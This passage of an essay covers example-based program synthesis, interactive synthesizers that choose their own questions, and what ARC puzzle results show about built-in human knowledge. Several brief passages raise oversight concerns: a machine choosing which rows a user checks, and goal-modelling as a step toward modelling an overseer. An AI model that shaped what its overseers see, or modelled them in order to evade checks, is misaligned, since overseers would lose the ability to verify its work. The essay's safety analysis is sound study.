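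The agent had one advantage, since only it could submit two attempts to the testing tool. But the algorithm sampled about 110 programs per problem, while the agent wrote at most three on average. To separate the effect of sampling from that of asking questions, Chan and Cotterell also sampled 112 programs from each model and returned one from the largest consistent group without asking any questions. For Olmo 3, this alone raised accuracy from about 6% to 16%, and the questions raised it to 24%. For Qwen2.5 32B, sampling more programs didn't help, and the whole gain came from the questions.

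How the algorithm chose inputs had a fairly small effect. Picking them at random required about one extra example per problem, and accuracy differed by at most six percentage points among the four selection rules tested. Choosing inputs by expected information gain therefore mostly saves the user effort.

### Why the algorithm stops at the wrong program

The runs that returned a program started with one example and had seen 2.3 to 2.7 on average by the end, so the machine typically asked one or two questions. If the model's probabilities were accurate, the returned program should match the target on the test inputs more than half the time. But only about 28% to 48% of the returned programs were correct, depending on the model. Some of the others may have matched the target on all 64 inputs and failed only on an unusual one that the testing tool found, but Chan and Cotterell attribute much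 of the problem to the overconfidence described in the previous section.

In another 13% to 49% of runs, the language model wrote no program that fitted the answers. Sampling more programs can help in those runs, but better questions can't. Accuracy was still rising as the number of programs increased from 64 to 256.

The prior also influences the questions. The benchmark has no spreadsheet column, so a language model generated the 64 test inputs, and the algorithm could query only those. In the main trial, the model generating the inputs was given all ten initial examples, even when the algorithm started from one. When that model was given only the one example, accuracy changed by no more than two points for five of the six models, but fell from 34.2% to 28.0% for Qwen2.5 32B. A synthesizer that queries the user about real rows, as Mayer's did, doesn't depend on generated inputs.

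The answers in these trials came from running the hidden function, whereas a person can get tired, mistype or change their mind. Mayer's study is therefore still the better evidence that people can answer such questions. Chan and Cotterell leave the problem of users who make mistakes to later work.

### When a language model answers for the user

*Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* describes a system that doesn't even need the user's answers. A language model writes 32 or more programs from one example, and the system runs them on the remaining inputs. It picks the input whose answer will eliminate the most programs in the worst case, which is again "'t Hooft" among the four names. It then asks a second language model which of the programs' outputs for that input is most plausible, and discards every program that gives a different one.

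The table shows the share of tasks for which every output was right when GPT-4.1 made the predictions. It covers only tasks where the system had both right and wrong candidates to choose from.

| Type of task | Random consistent program | GPT-4.1 predicts every output | Program chosen with GPT-4.1's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text editing | 66.6% | 85.7% | 93.3% |
| Python functions, with an English description | 70.6% | 59.7% | 85.9% |
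| One-row grid puzzles | 24.0% | 41.9% | 71.8% |

A language model can stand in for the user quite well, at least when it chooses from a short list of outputs. Choosing the program this way raised the success rate from 72.7% to 82.5% across all the text-editing tasks, including those with no correct candidate.

The model does best when the text is meaningful. In one task, the example output was "Belgium", taken from the details of a conference in Leuven. For a conference in "Corvallis, OR, USA", some programs returned "OR" and others "USA", and the model correctly chose "USA". In another task, the example input was a meaningless string beginning "worC", and the output was "wor". The target program copied everything before the first capital letter, but a program that copied the first three characters also fitted the example. Given a string beginning "htvpA", the model chose "htv" over the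 correct "htvp", which eliminated the target program. The researchers say it would have been better to ask the user.

These predictions add no information from the user. They are based on the second model's representation of what people want, so the system depends on a human model, in Kumar and Garrabrant's sense, at the step where Mayer's interface used a person's input.

### Where the user's intent goes

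When the machine asks the questions, it can no longer learn from which examples the user chose, apart from any they gave at the start. Chan and Cotterell's algorithm chooses each question using the prior, the test inputs and the answers so far.

The prior matters more when the machine chooses the inputs, because it determines which programs are candidates, which question comes next and when the questions end. Suppose a manager wants initials for forty employees and an "X" for each vacant post. If the manager could choose the inputs, typing "X" in row 41 would rule out the ordinary program at once. But when the machine chooses and the prior gives that program more than half of the probability, the algorithm returns it without asking anything. Expectations about typical users, which a designer might have hoped to leave out, can therefore prevent an unusual user from giving any examples.

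The suspicion that information only moves into the prior is at most half right, because the prior gains only a general expectation about users. The information about what this user wants still comes from their answers, and a single unexpected "T" can rule out every candidate the prior favoured.

Apart from the prior, the design has a safety drawback, which is that the machine decides which rows the user sees. Kumar and Garrabrant worry about systems that can predict what an overseer will check, and here the machine chooses what is checked. A fixed rule that picks rows where the candidates disagree is fairly harmless, but it never picks a row where all the candidates agree and are wrong. Users who rely only on the machine's questions to check the result will miss those errors, so they should also check some rows they choose themselves.

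## What the ARC puzzles show about built-in human knowledge

Most of the tasks so far have depended on human conventions, so a synthesizer needed some information about people in its prior. Learning from examples may not always require this. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the grid puzzles that Acquaviva and colleagues asked people to describe in words, is a better test because its designer tried to leave out everything people learn from language and culture.

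Chollet (2019) introduced ARC in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Each puzzle is a small case of programming by example, usually with two to five pairs of grids and no instructions. The solver has to draw the output for a new input grid, and one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. Chollet thought a machine that could match people on ARC would make it possible to program an AI "from demonstrations alone".

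### One puzzle and two rules that fit it

Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, discuss a puzzle they call "Bounding Box". Each input has a ragged light blue shape on a black background, and some of the black cells turn red in the output. Here is a small invented pair of the same kind, with B for light blue, R for red and a dot for black.

```
Input         Output
. . . . .     . . . . .
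. B . B .     . B R B .
. B B . .     . B B R .
. . . . .     . . . . .
```

Most people would probably imagine a rectangle drawn tightly around the shape and conclude that the black cells inside the rectangle turn red. But the pair also fits the rule that a black cell turns red if it shares a side with at least two light blue cells. The two rules give different outputs for an L-shaped input.

```
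Input      Rectangle rule    Neighbour rule
B . .      B R R             B . .
B . .      B R R             B R .
B B B      B B B             B B B
```

The rectangle rule treats the light blue cells as one object with a height and a width. The neighbour rule determines each cell's new colour only from the cells next to it, so it doesn't need objects. Another pair with a larger gap would exclude the neighbour rule, but by Goodman's argument other rules would still fit. A solver needs some reason to prefer the rectangle rule, and Chollet had a theory about why people prefer it.

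### The knowledge Chollet assumed

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that people have a few systems of "core knowledge" at birth or soon after, a more detailed version of Quine's idea of an innate sense of similarity. Chollet based his list of assumptions on her work. He assumes solvers expect objects to hold together, persist over time and affect each other by contact, and know that some objects are agents that pursue goals. He also assumes they can count, compare, add and subtract small numbers, and grasp basic geometry and topology, such as lines, rectangles, symmetry, rotation and whether the parts of a shape are connected.

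ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the benchmark, says it limits the puzzles to core knowledge because cultural knowledge would make comparisons between people and machines unfair. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) says the puzzles require only this innate knowledge, and no language or facts about the world. This implies that a solver can't do without core knowledge. If that is right, a synthesizer that learns from examples alone would still need some built-in human expectations.

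One item on the list, the expectation that some objects have goals, is a rudimentary model of agents. It isn't a human model in Kumar and Garrabrant's sense, because it contains nothing about what people in particular want or approve of. But it should still make a safety researcher hesitate, because a machine that already looks for agents and their goals has part of what it needs to model its overseer.

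It isn't clear that the puzzles require built-in knowledge of goals. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), which presents a related set of puzzles, states that Chollet assumed only objects, number and geometry. Chollet did include goals in his list, but he wrote that this prior "may not be strictly necessary". In one training puzzle, a green line has to reach a red one by turning whenever it hits a wall. A program can draw the green line without representing a goal, by going straight until something blocks the way and then turning, even though it is natural to see the line as trying to get somewhere.

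### How well people do

In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) tested 1,729 people on the 800 public puzzles of the original benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1. Most participants received five puzzles at random and had three attempts at each. On average, people solved 76.2% of the training puzzles and 64.2% of the harder evaluation puzzles. Many people dropped out, so the true average for the evaluation puzzles could be anywhere from 55.9% to 68.9%. Of the 800 puzzles, 790 were solved by at least one person, although only about ten people tried each one.

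In the study, 98.5% of the training puzzles were each solved by at least one participant within two attempts, but no single person attempted them all. Liao and Gu misread this figure as the share of training puzzles that a human expert can solve.

ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, keeps the same format but combines several rules in one puzzle. In one example, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit each one into a hole of the same shape. Chollet and colleagues tested candidate puzzles on 407 people, who produced the correct missing grid in 62% of 13,405 attempts. A puzzle could be included only if at least two people had solved some part of it within two attempts. The claim that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 therefore partly reflects how the designers chose the puzzles.

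This selection affects what we can learn about priors from the benchmark. A puzzle is kept or dropped based on whether people agree with its author about the answer, so the remaining puzzles will favor solvers who have whatever expectations people share.

The human results also can't separate core knowledge from what people have learned. Chollet and colleagues found no clear link between success and a person's job, technical experience or mathematical background, which supports their claim that the puzzles need no special training. But the participants were adults who had language and years of experience with pictures and puzzles, as well as whatever they were born with. Machines are more useful for this question because their builders can control what goes into them.

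### A network that trains on one puzzle

The strictest test is Liao and Gu's system, CompressARC, a neural network with 76,000 parameters that start at random values. For each puzzle, it trains for about 20 minutes on that puzzle alone, without any human text, and then gives its answer. It solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the training puzzles, with two guesses per puzzle.

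CompressARC works by looking for a short description of the puzzle. The network turns a set of random numbers, $z$, into a complete set of grids, including the missing one. Training adjusts the network's parameters and the average $\mu$ and spread $\Sigma$ of the random numbers to reduce

$$L = \mathrm{KL}\big(N(\mu,\Sigma)\,\|\,N(0,I)\big) + \text{cross-entropy}(\text{network's grids}, \text{known grids}).$$

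The first term measures how much information about the puzzle $z$ carries, compared with pure noise. The second measures how much more information is needed to correct the network's version of the grids the puzzle supplies. The second term excludes the missing output, so the network can fill it in freely. Liao and Gu hypothesize that the shortest description of the known grids will also fill in the missing one correctly.

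Like Solomonoff's preference for short programs, this method depends on the language used to measure length, and here the network's design acts as that language. Liao and Gu also leave the network's parameters out of the total, which they call "somewhat reckless".

Liao and Gu designed the network by hand for ARC and built a good deal of knowledge about the puzzles into it. It treats all colours alike except black, which is the background. Rotating or reflecting a puzzle, or changing the order of its pairs, doesn't change how the network handles it. The network has separate storage for facts about rows, columns, colours and directions, and operations that carry information across the grid in eight directions. It also excludes colours that don't appear in the puzzle. Liao and Gu never trained the network on the training puzzles, but they used them to improve the design.

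The "Bounding Box" puzzle shows how far such a design can go. After 50 training steps, the network preserved the light blue cells but scattered red and light blue over the black ones. By 100 steps, it kept the red inside an imaginary rectangle around the shape, and by 150 it had solved the puzzle. It had stored which rows and columns contained more light blue, although Liao and Gu couldn't tell how it located the rectangle's edges. The network has a place to store something about every row and column, so it can presumably describe a rectangle with little information. Without any experience of objects, it therefore reached the same answer people do, using a design that makes rectangles easy to describe.

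Liao and Gu also trained a U-Net, a standard image-processing network, on the same data, one puzzle at a time. It solved 0.75% of the evaluation puzzles. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the U-Net automatically scored zero on every puzzle whose input and output differed in size, and the two systems learn in different ways. But most of the gap probably comes from the design, because both networks had the same information from the puzzles.

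CompressARC lacks several items on Chollet's list. Liao and Gu report that it can't count, detect whether a shape is connected or simulate an agent. It also can't rotate or resize a shape. The puzzles it does solve therefore don't require the whole list. Solving a puzzle whose rule involves counting does require the ability to count, but that doesn't show that learners in general need a sense of number.

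### Small networks that train on many puzzles

Two other systems from 2025 also use no human text, but they learn from many puzzles at once. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has 27 million parameters, and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), presented in *Less is More* (2025), has 7 million. TRM runs the same small network repeatedly, revising its internal state. The table gives their scores on the public evaluation puzzles with two guesses. In the table, "test puzzles" means the example pairs of the puzzles in the test, without the answers.

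| System | Trained on | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | One puzzle at a time | 0.75% | not reported |
| CompressARC | One puzzle at a time | 20% | not reported |
| HRM, reduced version | Test puzzles | 31% | not reported |
| HRM | Training and test puzzles | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | Training and test puzzles | 44.6% | 7.8% |

The scores on ARC-AGI-2 are low, and Chollet and colleagues warn that results below 5% are usually noise.

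These networks have less hand-made structure than CompressARC, but their training data makes up for it. TRM's developers made 1,000 altered copies of each example by swapping colours, rotating and reflecting the grids, and shifting their contents. From these copies the network could learn that the particular colours and the orientation usually don't matter, which Liao and Gu had built into CompressARC. According to Liao and Gu, the training puzzles themselves are meant to teach a system about objects, goals, number and geometry, so a network that trains on them learns core knowledge from examples that people wrote to illustrate it.

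The reduced version of HRM had no training puzzles but still reached 31%, about three-quarters of the full model's score, so most of the performance didn't depend on puzzles written for teaching. But it did train on the examples from all the test puzzles together, and people wrote those too.

*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) raises a further doubt about how much of TRM's score reflects general reasoning, rather than knowledge of this particular set of puzzles and extra computation when it answers. The doubt arises because TRM learns a separate code for each puzzle, which tells the network which one it is working on. A synthesizer for everyday use would have to handle tasks its builders had never seen, so it would need to train again for each new user, as CompressARC does for each puzzle.

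Brute-force program search, an older method, needs no training. In the first ARC competition, in 2020, the best entry solved 20% of a hidden set of puzzles, and the teams together solved 49%. Most of the successful entries used this method, according to Chollet and colleagues. The human knowledge in such a search is in the DSL, as it is in Flash Fill.

### Why large models don't settle the question

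Large language models do much better than any of these systems. A preview of OpenAI's o3 scored about 88% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in late 2024, using a lot of computing. ARC-AGI-2 was at first much harder for them, and no model in Chollet and colleagues' May 2025 table scored above 3%. Newer models have since made rapid progress on the third version of the benchmark.

These scores can't show which priors a solver needs. Human text is full of objects, counting, shapes and people pursuing goals, so a model trained on it has been exposed to everything on Chollet's list and much more. To find out whether one item mattered, researchers would have to train two models on text that differed only in that item, but removing every trace of counting or goals from the training text would be very hard.

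A correct grid also doesn't show how the solver got there. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) makes this point using ConceptARC, whose puzzles test one concept at a time. Three reasoning models given the grids as text approached and sometimes surpassed human accuracy. But a model might reach the right grid through something like the neighbour rule, so accuracy doesn't necessarily measure a grasp of the concept, although many studies treat it as if it did. A model that can do this reliably doesn't need the human concept to solve the puzzles.

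### Games where the goal is hidden

ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, replaces the example pairs with small games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that players are never told the objective and must infer both how the game works and what counts as winning. They press keys or click on a coloured grid and watch what changes. The machine therefore chooses its own inputs, as in the previous section, but no user supplies a target output. The only evidence of what the designer wants is that a level ends when the player meets its conditions.

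In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7 on the semi-private games. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness for like-for-like comparisons between companies' models.

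With the Provider Adapter, Astra at its highest reasoning setting needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. It kept notes in its own compact shorthand of objects, coordinates and rules. ARC Prize says the games contain only core knowledge, but Astra had also learned from human writing, so its success is no better evidence than o3's of which priors are necessary.

People don't rely on core knowledge alone in these games either. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played, and analysed 144 successful runs. In 25.7% of the runs, the player compared the game to something outside it. One player thought an object was a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, but gave up the idea when it didn't work. Language-model agents made outside comparisons in 21.8% of their successful runs, likening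 one game to peg solitaire and another to the puzzle Lights Out. Another player guessed correctly that a green endpoint was the goal and headed for it before seeing what it did, which was a guess about how people design games.

The players and the agents often described the same games differently. Half of the human runs included a rough description that left out details, such as saying that an enemy "follows" the player, compared with 14.3% of the agents' successful runs. One agent recorded an enemy's route as a list of five row numbers. People speaking aloud may leave out details they know, so their understanding could differ less from the agents' than their descriptions do. Still, the descriptions suggest that a solver can succeed without describing the game as a person would.

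### Which learners need core knowledge

The evidence is against a very strong reading of Chollet's claim, that no learner could manage without core knowledge. CompressARC can't count or simulate agents, yet it learns new rules from a handful of grids. Chollet himself discusses the No Free Lunch theorem, under which no learner does better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. Core knowledge is therefore only one possible inductive bias, and a learner biased towards objects will do well where there are objects but badly where the neighbour rule holds.

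Core knowledge is partly just an efficient starting point, which a learner could replace with enough experience. HRM and TRM learned from puzzles much of what Liao and Gu had to build in, and large models learned far more from text. But people made those puzzles and texts, so the models learned human expectations from them.

The evidence best supports the claim that a solver needs preferences that lead it to the same answers as the people who wrote the puzzles. The examples fit several rules, and an answer counts as right because the puzzle's author intended it and other people agreed. The gap between the U-Net and CompressARC shows how much a suitable bias can matter when the data is the same. None of the results shows that a solver needs Chollet's four kinds of knowledge to reach those answers, and no experiment here removed them one at a time.

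A better test would use puzzles in which human expectations are wrong. For example, objects in a game might vanish whenever the player moved away. If core knowledge helps only because designers share it, people should learn such a game more slowly than a learner with no expectations about objects. Liu and colleagues call for games that violate familiar priors, but they haven't yet tested any.

For the grid puzzles, knowledge of agents and their goals seems to be the easiest item on Chollet's list to leave out. This is the most useful result for someone building a synthesizer with as little information about people as possible, because that item is also the most worrying. A preference for rectangles or symmetry, by comparison, would barely help a machine fool an overseer. Knowledge of goals may be harder to leave out for ARC-AGI-3, where the player has to work out what the designer wants.
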